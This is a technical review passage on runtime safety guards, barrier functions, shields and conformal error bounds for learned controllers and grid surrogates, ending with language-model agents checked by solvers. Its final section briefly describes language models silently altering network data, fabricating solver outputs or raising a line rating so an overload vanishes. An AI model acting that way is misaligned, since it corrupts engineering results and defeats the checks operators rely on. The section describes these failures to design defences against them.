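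L + max(0, q − 0.3) + max(0, q − 0.5) + max(0, q − 0.7) + … ≤ 5.0.

Each term after L is the further rise in one step while the valve closes at full speed. From 4.3 m, the largest inflow that meets this condition is about 0.53, so a guard that interferes as little as possible would reduce the proposed 0.6 to 0.53.

The states that meet the condition form an invariant set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of invariance. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once in the set, always stays there. A set is control invariant if at least one permitted controller makes it forward invariant. The set of all levels up to 5.0 m is not control invariant, because if the tank is at 4.8 m with an inflow of 0.6, no controller can keep the level from exceeding 5.0 m. The smaller set of states that meet the condition is control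 invariant, because closing the valve at full speed always keeps the tank in it.

### Simplex: a trusted fallback and a switching rule

The Simplex architecture came from a problem in factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because every copy contains the same design error.

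Simplex combines a complex, unverified controller with a simple, trusted fallback and a rule for switching between them. The unverified controller communicates with the rest of the plant only through the trusted part, which can therefore block its commands. Sha and his co-authors divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into the control software. The researchers report that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it.

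The switching rule rejects any command that might take the system into a state from which the fallback can't recover it, and accepts all others, even if nobody can tell whether they are good. For the tank, the fallback is to close the valve at full speed, and the rule is the inequality above. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for the 777, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can stabilise.

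*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. They also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a way to switch back, and they retrain the neural controller after it issues unsafe commands.

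The fallback may also be too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation and prove that the resulting system is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally output unsafe commands, but the guarded system provably avoids collisions.

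### Shields computed from written rules

A program can also compute the switching rule from a specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. They write the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("in the next step") to ordinary logic. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one-second steps, the rule for opening the valve is

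G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

In words, whenever the valve is closed now and open in the next step, it must also be open in the two steps after that. The shield also needs a coarse model of the tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw 0 to 1. The program then computes the shield as follows:

1. It translates the rules and the coarse model into a game between two players. One player chooses the valve setting, and the other chooses how the water level responds, within the coarse model. The game for this tank has 602 states.
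2. It finds every state from which the first player can avoid breaking a rule forever, whatever the second player does. These states form an invariant set.
3. It builds a shield that allows an action only if the next state is certain to be in that set.

The shield for this tank prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve can add 6 litres during the three seconds it stays open if nobody draws water. A one-step check would still allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since the level one second later would be at most 99.

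A shield can give the learning software a list of allowed actions, or it can check the action the software chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, given the coarse model. The guarantee also depends on that model. If a burst of pressure pushed the inflow to 3 litres per second, the model would no longer describe the tank and the proof would not apply.

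### Control barrier functions

Aircraft and many plants change continuously, so a list of states and actions fits them poorly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed a method for such systems, with cars as the intended application. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state x is safe. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u under a command u, the guard requires

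∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. This is the general form of the voltage rule that Ajeyemi and colleagues used, so the safety margin h must shrink ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

The guard then solves a small quadratic program. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes it as minimising ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to this inequality, where u_nom is the command the model proposed. This projects the proposed command onto the set of commands that keep the system safe over time. If there is always a permitted command that satisfies the inequality, the set of safe states is forward invariant.

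For the tank, h is 5.0 − L. If the rule is applied once per step with α at 0.5, the level can rise by at most half the remaining distance to 5.0 m in each step. At 4.3 m, the inflow can be at most 0.45, which brings the level to 4.65 m. The next inflow can be at most 0.275, and the valve can close fast enough to reach that. With α at 1, the rule is the same as the one-step check and allows an inflow of 0.6, which brings the level to 4.8 m. The next inflow must be 0.3 or less, but the valve can get down only to 0.4, so the quadratic program has no solution.

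*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety rules and the limits of valves and motors. For linear systems, it derives tests that show in advance where the guard's program has a solution and whether a different constant would help. Without such a test, a guard can fail in the situations engineers installed it to handle.

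### Flight tests on an F-16

Aviation already uses guards of this kind, under the name "runtime assurance". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one called Auto GCAS, which prevents military jets from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up.

Singletary and colleagues tested a less abrupt guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Computing a control-invariant set for an aircraft is very hard, so their guard simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state. It records the smallest safety margin during the simulated turn and checks that the aircraft can complete it. If the result, h, is zero or more, the aircraft can still be kept safe. The guard then sends the aircraft the command

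(1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command), with λ = exp(−β max(0, h)),

where β is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load a pilot feels in a hard turn or pull-up. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. In another test, the guard had nearly full control for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to turn into a forbidden area.

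The guard enforced the g-force limits less exactly. It capped the commanded load, but the aircraft overshot the command slightly, so the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds. The guard also worsened handling, because it became active relatively far from the altitude floor and the aircraft bounced mildly up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.

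In these tests, the human pilot stood in for the unverified controller. The guard handled deliberately bad commands on a real aircraft, which is strong evidence for the method. But a pilot trying to break the limits triggers a guard far more often than normal flying would, so the tests do not show how often it would interrupt a competent AI pilot.

### How often guards intervene, and at what cost

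*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports how often a guard corrected a learned drone controller. Over 180 missions with one version of the controller, the guard made the drone back off an average of 0.87 times per mission and nudged it sideways 2.05 times. Together, these corrections took 6.7 seconds per mission. On one type of mission, the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the guard and in 19 of 36 with it. The guard improved performance as well as safety, probably because an unguarded mistake can end a mission.

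*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a guard on a simulated 14-bus grid. The guard simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit. Each run begins with the forced loss of a line and lasts at most 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with line loading as a fraction of the line's rating.

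| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no guard | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with guard | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with guard | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The guard tripled the first controller's survival time and vetoed about 15% of its actions. But the peak loading still averaged 14% above the rating. Losing a line can overload others before the guard has anything to veto. The controller could also do little about an overload, since it could only disconnect a line or do nothing. Malik adds that a one-step check may miss overloads that develop later, as in the tank. In the third row, a learned policy chose from a broader range of actions, and the guard hardly ever had to intervene.

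In 30 runs without a forced outage, the guarded controller survived longer than the unguarded one (187.6 steps, compared with 164.3) and earned a higher reward, so the guard did not visibly reduce performance. On a 118-bus grid, though, the guard made little difference. An unguarded controller survived every run with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a guard.

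These figures are weak evidence. Malik's preprint still has placeholder text where its charts should be. It also gives 10.0 vetoes per run in one table and 12.4 in another for what appears to be the same test, and describes what replaces a vetoed action in two different ways.

Interventions can also cause failures. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied a drone controller with an internal memory of recent events. A supervisor took over to avoid other traffic, then handed control back. With an ordinary controller, about 47% of otherwise successful missions failed when the interruptions occurred at random in risky situations. Controllers designed to account for interruptions reduced this to 24–38%. The override may prevent a collision but leave the controller in a situation its training did not cover, so engineers need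 to test the model and the guard together.

One way to reduce interventions is to train the model with the guard in place. *CommonPower* (2024), a software framework for smart grids, can subtract a penalty from the learner's reward whenever the guard changes an action. A training penalty gives no guarantee, so the guard has to stay on after training.

### Checking a recommendation before anyone acts on it

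The same idea works for analysis, where the output is an answer or a recommendation. Sha explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, and then check whether the result is in order, which is simple to do. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, and usually fast. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex generally as a technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

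For a power grid, the unverified program is a surrogate that proposes generator settings, and the guard is a simulation that checks them. The simulation computes the flow on every line and, if the operator requires N-1 security, repeats the calculation for the loss of each single component. If the settings violate any limit, the operator discards them and runs a conventional solver. Klamkin and colleagues' duality-gap test is a similar guard for cost. The method does not depend on what produced the settings, so it can also check those suggested by a language model.

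An analysis program is easier to guard than a controller in one respect, because it can return no answer and leave the current plan in place. An aircraft's controller must issue a command at every moment. Slow systems also leave time to check the model's output. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which a simulated copy of a building suggests changes to temperature settings and the existing control loops apply them. Temperature and carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough to allow several minutes between actions.

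However, simulating a single moment has the same weakness as the one-step check on the tank. Suppose the town's demand is 95 MW now and will be 110 MW in five minutes. A surrogate recommends 70 MW from the remote plant and 25 MW from the local one, which meets every limit. But the local plant can add only 10 MW in five minutes, so the town will have 105 MW, 5 MW less than it needs. Running the local plant at 30 MW and the remote one at 65 MW now would avoid the shortfall. To detect the problem in advance, the guard must also simulate the next interval, using a demand forecast.

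A guard also checks only the rules it contains. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced random faults into a car's high-level commands and found that a guard on the car's basic movements was not enough to keep the mission correct. For example, a car can change safely into the wrong lane. Similarly, a simulation that checks line flows will pass a dispatch that is feasible but needlessly expensive.

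### Faulty sensors, slow fallbacks and overcautious guards

A guard depends on accurate measurements of the system's state. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.2 m too low, showing 4.1 m when the level is 4.3 m. The guard calculates that with an inflow of 0.6 the level will peak at 5.0 m, its limit, and allows the inflow. The real level peaks at 5.2 m. If engineers know that the sensor is never more than 0.2 m off, they can lower the guard's limit to 4.8 m, which reduces the usable storage. They can't choose a safe margin if the error has no known bound, for example because an attacker has falsified the reading. The model usually relies on the same sensors as its guard, so one fault can cause errors in both.

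Errors in the guard's model of the system have a similar effect. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that under disturbances, a system with a barrier function stays within an enlarged safe set, which may include some unsafe states. In flight testing, engineers often do not know the aircraft's behaviour well enough to predict its next states exactly. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) therefore uses simulated flights to calibrate a statistical warning for the pilot, which gives weaker assurance than an invariant set.

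The fallback also has to act in time. If the tank's valve starts to close one step late after an inflow of 0.5, the level rises from 4.7 m to 5.1 m. Allowing for that delay lowers the largest safe inflow from 0.53 to 0.40. A conventional solver that takes several seconds is fast enough as a fallback for a dispatch every five minutes, but too slow for a fault that automatic protection must clear in a fraction of a second. Unfamiliar conditions may also cause the guard to reject many answers at once, suddenly increasing demand on the fallback.

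A slow guard causes the same problem as a slow fallback. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists predictable computing time among the requirements for industrial guards. The paper offers a learned approximation of its guard for systems with very little time to compute, but its formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

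Overcautious guards waste capacity or stop the system from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a barrier function can leave a system stuck at an unintended resting point or circling indefinitely. For example, a drone whose destination lies directly behind an obstacle may hover safely in front of the obstacle forever.

Rules can also conflict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane. The original shield is built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield deadlocks. The paper's method detects the broken assumption, changes the specification so that the pump has to run only when there is no methane,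 and computes a new shield during operation. This keeps the pump from igniting the gas but may let the mine flood, a tradeoff that the engineers who wrote the original rules did not choose.

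## Bounding the probability of a violation

A guard needs a fast, trusted way to check each answer, and proofs over all inputs become very slow as networks grow. When neither a guard nor a proof is practical, engineers can still measure how often a model is wrong and add a safety margin that keeps its error rate below a chosen level. This guarantee is weaker than f(x) ∈ F(x) because it allows some answers to break a limit and bounds only how often that happens.

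A bound on the probability of a violation has practical advantages. Calculating it requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works for a simple formula, a network with billions of parameters or a vendor's product whose weights are secret. It also resembles the way engineers already state reliability, as a rate such as failures per million hours of operation. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) argues that a budget for violations matches how grid operators reason about risk.

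### Turning past errors into a margin

The best-known method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes its simplest version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a surrogate predicts the flow on a 70 MW line, and the operator will tolerate an error rate of 5%.

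1. The engineers train the model on one set of solved cases and then leave it unchanged.
2. They run it on 199 other solved cases, the calibration set, and record how far the true flow exceeded each prediction.
3. They sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest as the margin. For n cases and an error rate α, the rule is to take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.95 × 200 = 190.
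4. They add the margin to every new prediction. If it is 4 MW, the operator accepts a predicted flow only up to 66 MW.

This works because, if the next case is of the same kind as the other 199, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list of errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

This argument holds for any model, although a poor model gets a wide margin. It requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 200 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but 199 summer afternoons followed by a winter evening are not.

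### What a 5% error rate permits

An operator who screens 10,000 cases a day should still expect about 500 to fall outside the margin. Many of these errors will be harmless. For example, a flow of 40 MW where the model predicted 30 MW does not threaten a 70 MW line. But the errors can also be concentrated among the cases the operator accepts. If the operator accepts only 1,000 cases and all 500 errors are among them, half of the accepted cases could overload the line while the guarantee still holds.

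The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 199 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically lies between about 3.5% and 6.5%, or 350 to 650 cases a day.

A stricter rate requires more data. At 0.1%, the rule requires the 200th smallest of 199 errors, which does not exist, so the margin becomes infinite. The engineers would need at least 999 calibration cases, and would still expect ten errors a day to exceed the margin. Reducing that to one a day would take at least 9,999 cases.

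### Bounding the size of a violation

An error rate counts an overload of 0.1 MW the same as one of 30 MW. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to bound the average of any loss that the user chooses, provided that the loss has a maximum B and never increases as the margin grows. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in calibration case i with margin λ, the method chooses the smallest margin for which

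(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the largest possible loss for the next case, whose actual loss is still unknown. Suppose the loss is the overload in megawatts, capped at 20, and the target is an average of 0.5 MW. The overloads in the 199 calibration cases may then add up to at most 80 MW, because (80 + 20)/200 = 0.5. If the loss is instead 1 for an error outside the margin and 0 otherwise, a 5% target allows nine such errors in calibration, so the margin is again the 190th smallest error.

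The bound can be tight. In a medical-imaging test with 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the pixels that show a polyp. They missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

Grids may not satisfy the condition on the loss, because a wider margin on one line can shift power to another line and overload it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They therefore assign each margin the worst loss at that margin or any wider one, which is safe but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves an approximate bound without the condition, if the calibration set is large compared with the number of margins considered. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the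 choice of margin to be stable, meaning that adding or removing one case barely affects the result.

*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reserves, the spare capacity that operators hold against errors in wind and solar forecasts. The usual approach is to build a set that covers, say, 95% of possible outcomes and schedule enough reserve for every outcome in the set. This is often more than necessary, because many outcomes outside the set would not have broken any limit. The paper's method sizes the set by how often the grid breaks its limits.

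They tested the method on two small grids, scheduling 15 minutes ahead with the DC equations. The share of cases in which the limits held came within about three percentage points of the target. The usual approach overshot the target by more than eleven points and cost more. However, with a 95% target, even a three-point shortfall would raise the violation rate from 5% to 8%.

### Learned constraints inside an optimiser

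Sometimes the limit is known only through data. For example, no simple formula gives a reactor's output from its temperature and dimensions. Engineers can train a model of the relationship and place it inside an optimisation program that searches for the cheapest design the model accepts. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that the optimiser systematically exploits the model's errors. If the model wrongly accepts five designs out of 100 and those five are the cheapest, the optimiser will choose a bad design every time.

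Their method puts a conformal margin into the program. If the output has to be at least 50, the program requires

ĥ(x) − q·û(x) ≥ 50,

where ĥ(x) is the predicted output of design x, û(x) is a second model's estimate of the typical error there, and q comes from the calibration cases. The margin is therefore wider where the model is less reliable. The size of the program does not grow with the number of calibration cases.

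The theorem states that any design the program accepts meets the true limit with probability at least 1 − α, under an assumption that Ovalle and colleagues call mild. The assumption is that, among designs that truly meet the limit and among those that break it, the program's acceptance of a design does not affect the chance that the conformal interval contains the true output. This cannot hold for designs that break the limit, though the proof applies it to them too. The program accepts a design only if the whole interval lies within the limit, so the interval for an accepted design that breaks the limit must miss the true output. Without the assumption, the calibration bounds how often a randomly drawn design both breaks the limit and is accepted, but not how often an accepted design breaks the limit. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could fail and call it an unavoidable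 compromise.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The team optimised a reactor that turns methane into hydrogen and benzene, using 800 simulated cases for training and 200 for calibration. Across 100 problems with different costs, their designs met the true limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, with all four model types they tried. Programs with a single model and no margin never reached 90%. Ensembles of up to 50 models came close only when the models were neural networks.

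The other neural-network methods found designs that cost about 7% less on average than the conformal program's, or about 8% less for the ensemble that also met the target. The conformal program ran about a hundred times as fast as the ensembles. In a second test, on planning food-aid baskets that people would want to eat, the difference in cost was about 1%, and only the conformal program reached its target. But another neural network supplied the "true" appeal of each basket in that test, and all the problems in each test shared one calibration set.

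### Rare conditions inside a good average

The main objection to these guarantees is that they average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a grid is under stress in 4% of hours, and the margin is too small in every one of them. If it is also too small in 1% of the other hours, the overall error rate is just under 5%, so a 95% guarantee holds even though the margin fails whenever the operator most needs it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which predictions that are right for 95% of patients could be wrong for everyone under 25.

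No useful method can remedy this by providing conditional coverage, a 95% guarantee for each input, under every possible distribution. Earlier work proved that such a method's intervals would have infinite expected length, because a finite data set cannot rule out a sudden change in behaviour at an input it does not contain.

Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. A 99.5% margin meets it, because even if all the cases outside the margin fell in one such subgroup, they would make up only 5% of it. With 199 calibration cases, that margin equals the largest error in the set. They proved that no method can do much better in general.

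Engineers can get a guarantee for each group of conditions if they choose the groups in advance, for example by calibrating winter peaks separately. Each group then needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 5% error rate. This works for conditions that recur, but not for a combination of heat, drought and outages that the grid has never experienced. Engineers can simulate such a combination, but the guarantee then covers only the simulated cases.

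### When conditions change

Distribution shift, a difference between calibration and use, weakens the average guarantee too. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability has changed by more than ρ since calibration, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − ρ. Suppose demand exceeded 70 MW on 2% of days in the calibration year and exceeds it on 12% now. Then ρ is at least 0.10, and the permitted error rate rises from 5% to at least 15%. An operator rarely knows ρ in advance.

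The margin can itself cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that new margins change how the controllers behave, which may change the errors the margins have to cover.

Detecting a shift is not enough to predict its effect. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks but were almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to fail worst.

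One response is to reweight the calibration cases. If evenings with heavy load are three times as common as before, each one in the calibration set counts three times. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this requires knowing accurately how the frequencies have changed. Reweighting also requires the relation between inputs and outputs to stay the same, and the loss of a line changes that relation.

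Gibbs and Candès recalibrate continuously instead. After each case, their method updates the error rate αₜ that it uses to choose the next margin:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last case fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.005, an error lowers αₜ from 5% to 4.525%, which usually widens the margin. Nineteen successes then bring it back. The long-run error rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. In a test on share prices, a fixed method failed on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

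But with these settings, the theorem guarantees an error rate between 4% and 6% only after about 19,100 cases, or 66 days of dispatch every five minutes. All the errors could occur in one storm. The method also requires the true answer after each case, which an operator who skips the exact calculation won't have.

### Auditing every operating point

Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute, combines a surrogate with a steady supply of exact answers. The task is N-1 screening for overloaded lines, limited to the loss of single lines. For each operating point (one set of generator outputs, loads and connections), the method works as follows:

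1. A linear approximation estimates the flows after each outage and gives the outage a danger score.
2. The program draws a random sample of outages without looking at their scores, and runs a full AC power flow on each. This sample is the audit.
3. It tries possible score thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each one, it counts the overloads among the audited outages below the threshold and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true rate. It keeps the last threshold before the limit first exceeds the budget.
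4. It runs a full AC power flow on every outage above the threshold. The outages below it that were not in the audit go unchecked.

Most of the tests used a budget of 15% and a confidence level of 90%. For a single threshold and audit size, 15 audited outages without an overload are enough, because if the true rate were 15%, the chance of finding no overloads would be 0.85¹⁵, or 8.7%. Manoharan's program also chooses among eight audit sizes, which raises the minimum to 27.

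The guarantee does not require the future to resemble the past, because the audited outages come from the same list that the program is about to skip. If the surrogate is poor, the audit finds more overloads and the program checks more outages, which increases computation rather than risk. The theorem bounds the overload rate among all outages below the threshold. If the audit covers a fifth of these, the bound for the unchecked ones is somewhat higher, about 19%.

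Manoharan tested the method on three public grids, scaling the loads to create stress.

| Grid | Outages per operating point | Outages that overload a line | Outages solved exactly | Overloads among unchecked outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 71% | 1.2% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 47% or 23% | 0.3% |

The paper gives both 47% and 23% for the largest grid. Only 47% fits its claim that the method saves 29% to 75% of the power-flow calculations, because 23% would mean a saving of 77%. On the 300-bus grid, screening takes about 0.8 seconds instead of 3. The last column corresponds to roughly 0.6, 1, and 3 or 4 missed overloads per operating point.

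A second comparison used the 1,354-bus grid after a shift in operating conditions.

| Screening method | Overloads among unchecked outages | Outages solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scores alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear scores with a 10% buffer | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring outages, same cost as the audit method | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

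The calibrated threshold in the third row is essentially split conformal prediction, and it did worst. Continuous recalibration could not get below about 50% on this grid either. Under stress, 97% of the outages that caused overloads received scores that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from the safe outages.

Manoharan also tested a shift caused by changing the controller. On a heavily loaded 300-bus grid, the new controller minimised cost without considering outages, and the share of outages causing an overload rose from 30% to 61%. A threshold calibrated on the old controller let through 16.6%, just over the budget. The audited method let through 4.3%, but it had to solve 84% of the outages exactly, a saving of only 16%.

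These results are far better than the guarantee requires. For the largest grid, with 47% of outages solved exactly, the bound would allow about 170 missed overloads at one operating point. At 90% confidence, it would allow about 29 of a day's 288 five-minute operating points to exceed the budget, although none did in nearly 400,000 simulated trials. Stricter budgets reduce the work saved. With a 5% budget, the program must check every outage on the 118-bus grid, and with a 1% budget it saves work only on the largest grid.

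The N-1 criterion, by contrast, allows no missed overloads. The audit also treats slight and severe overloads alike, and the guarantee does not cover voltage limits or outages that split the grid. Manoharan presents the method as a way to decide which outages to check first, and suggests always checking the few with the most serious consequences. Where policy requires every outage to be checked, the operator must still check them all.

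## Letting language models propose and solvers decide

The surrogates described so far replace a solver's calculation with a fast estimate. Engineers usually give language models a different job. The model reads a request in plain English, sets up the study and explains the result, while a simulator, optimiser or logic solver computes every number. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) makes this division of work a rule for its power-flow agent, a language model that can run other programs and read their output.

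Many planning questions, such as which transmission corridor is weakest under stress, are easy to put into words but hard to write as optimisation problems. Konjicija and Peleš (2026) argue in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* that, because of parallel computers, the slowest part of the work is now the engineer's setup and interpretation of each run. The calculation itself needs no language model. One of their power flow calculations takes about 0.02 seconds, while a single language model call takes 20 to 30 seconds.

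Language models can also corrupt the data they work with. *PFAgent* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models "silently alter network specifications" when writing simple load-flow programs. *GridMind* (2025) instructs its model never to fabricate solver outputs and to call a tool for all numerical data. A prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow such instructions, so a conventional program still has to check the model's commands and the solver's results.

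### One request, from question to answer

Suppose the town's operator types: "The remote line will be limited to 65 MW from five o'clock. What is the cheapest way to supply 110 MW?" The remote plant costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the local one $50. A system like AgentiGrid, which Konjicija and Peleš built, would handle the request as follows:

1. The language model turns the request into a formal problem. Here, that is to minimise 20r + 50l subject to r + l = 110, with r between 0 and 65 and l between 0 and 60. In AgentiGrid, the model does not write equations but chooses from 16 permitted commands, such as changing a line's rating.
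2. An ordinary program checks the commands against the network data. It rejects a command for a line that does not exist, for example, and returns the error to the model. It applies valid commands to a copy of the grid file.
3. The solver finds the optimum, which is 65 MW remote and 45 MW local at $3,550 an hour.
4. A program compares the result with the limits.
5. The language model reads a short summary of the result. It then either proposes another run or writes the answer, which is to run the plants at 65 and 45 MW, for $150 an hour more than with the line at its usual 70 MW.

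### Where errors enter

The translation in the first step can be wrong. If the model applies the 65 MW limit to the local plant instead of the line, the solver returns 70 and 40 MW, which is correct for the problem it was given but overloads the line by 5 MW. The check in the fourth step catches this only if its limits come from a source the model cannot edit. AgentiGrid's permitted commands include changing line ratings and voltage limits, and its program checks for violations against the changed file. Studying a derated line requires changing its rating, but a model could also make an overload disappear by raising the rating.

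The model can also omit a constraint. Suppose the local plant is producing 25 MW at five minutes to five. Its ramping limit lets it reach only 35 MW by five o'clock, so the town will have at most 100 MW and no acceptable answer exists. A solver not given the ramping limit still returns 65 and 45 MW, and a check built from the same incomplete problem accepts that answer.

Finally, the written answer can misstate a correct result, for example by claiming that the line has 5 MW to spare when it is at its limit. AgentiGrid reduces this risk by having a program produce the report's tables and charts. But a language model still decides the type of question and which run answers it best. If the user asked how much load the grid can take, the best run is the feasible one closest to failure. If the model's classification fails, the program chooses the cheapest run, which for this question is probably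 the original grid with no added load.

### Calculating with and without a solver

Strong models can now solve small engineering problems without a professional solver. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three agents on 41 kinds of task, including fault currents, relay settings and battery schedules. The agents could write their own code, and a separate program recalculated each answer and checked its constraints. An agent running GPT-5.5 met every constraint on 40 of the 41 public tasks and on all 41 new variants, while one running a free version of DeepSeek did so on 39 public tasks and 40 variants.

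However, these tasks involve networks of only a few buses, and cheaper models did worse. The average scores of four cheaper models ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 out of 1 with one agent program and from 0.44 to 0.85 with another. Their errors included a fault current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the limits on stored energy. Trashchenkov notes that a person skimming the explanation would not notice such errors, which show up only when a program recalculates the answer.

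Feedback from a simulator makes a big difference on a larger grid. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on cases in which a power-flow program finds no solution because the grid lacks reactive power. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch capacitors and reactors, or change transformer taps. A search had already confirmed that each case could be solved in at most ten such steps. In the simplest setup, the model read a description of the grid and wrote a list of actions without seeing their effects. In the second, it could test each action in the simulator before choosing one. The third divided this work among three roles, all played by the same model. The table gives the success rates of four of the models on 46 cases from an 89-bus grid.

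| Model | No feedback | One agent with feedback | Three roles with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

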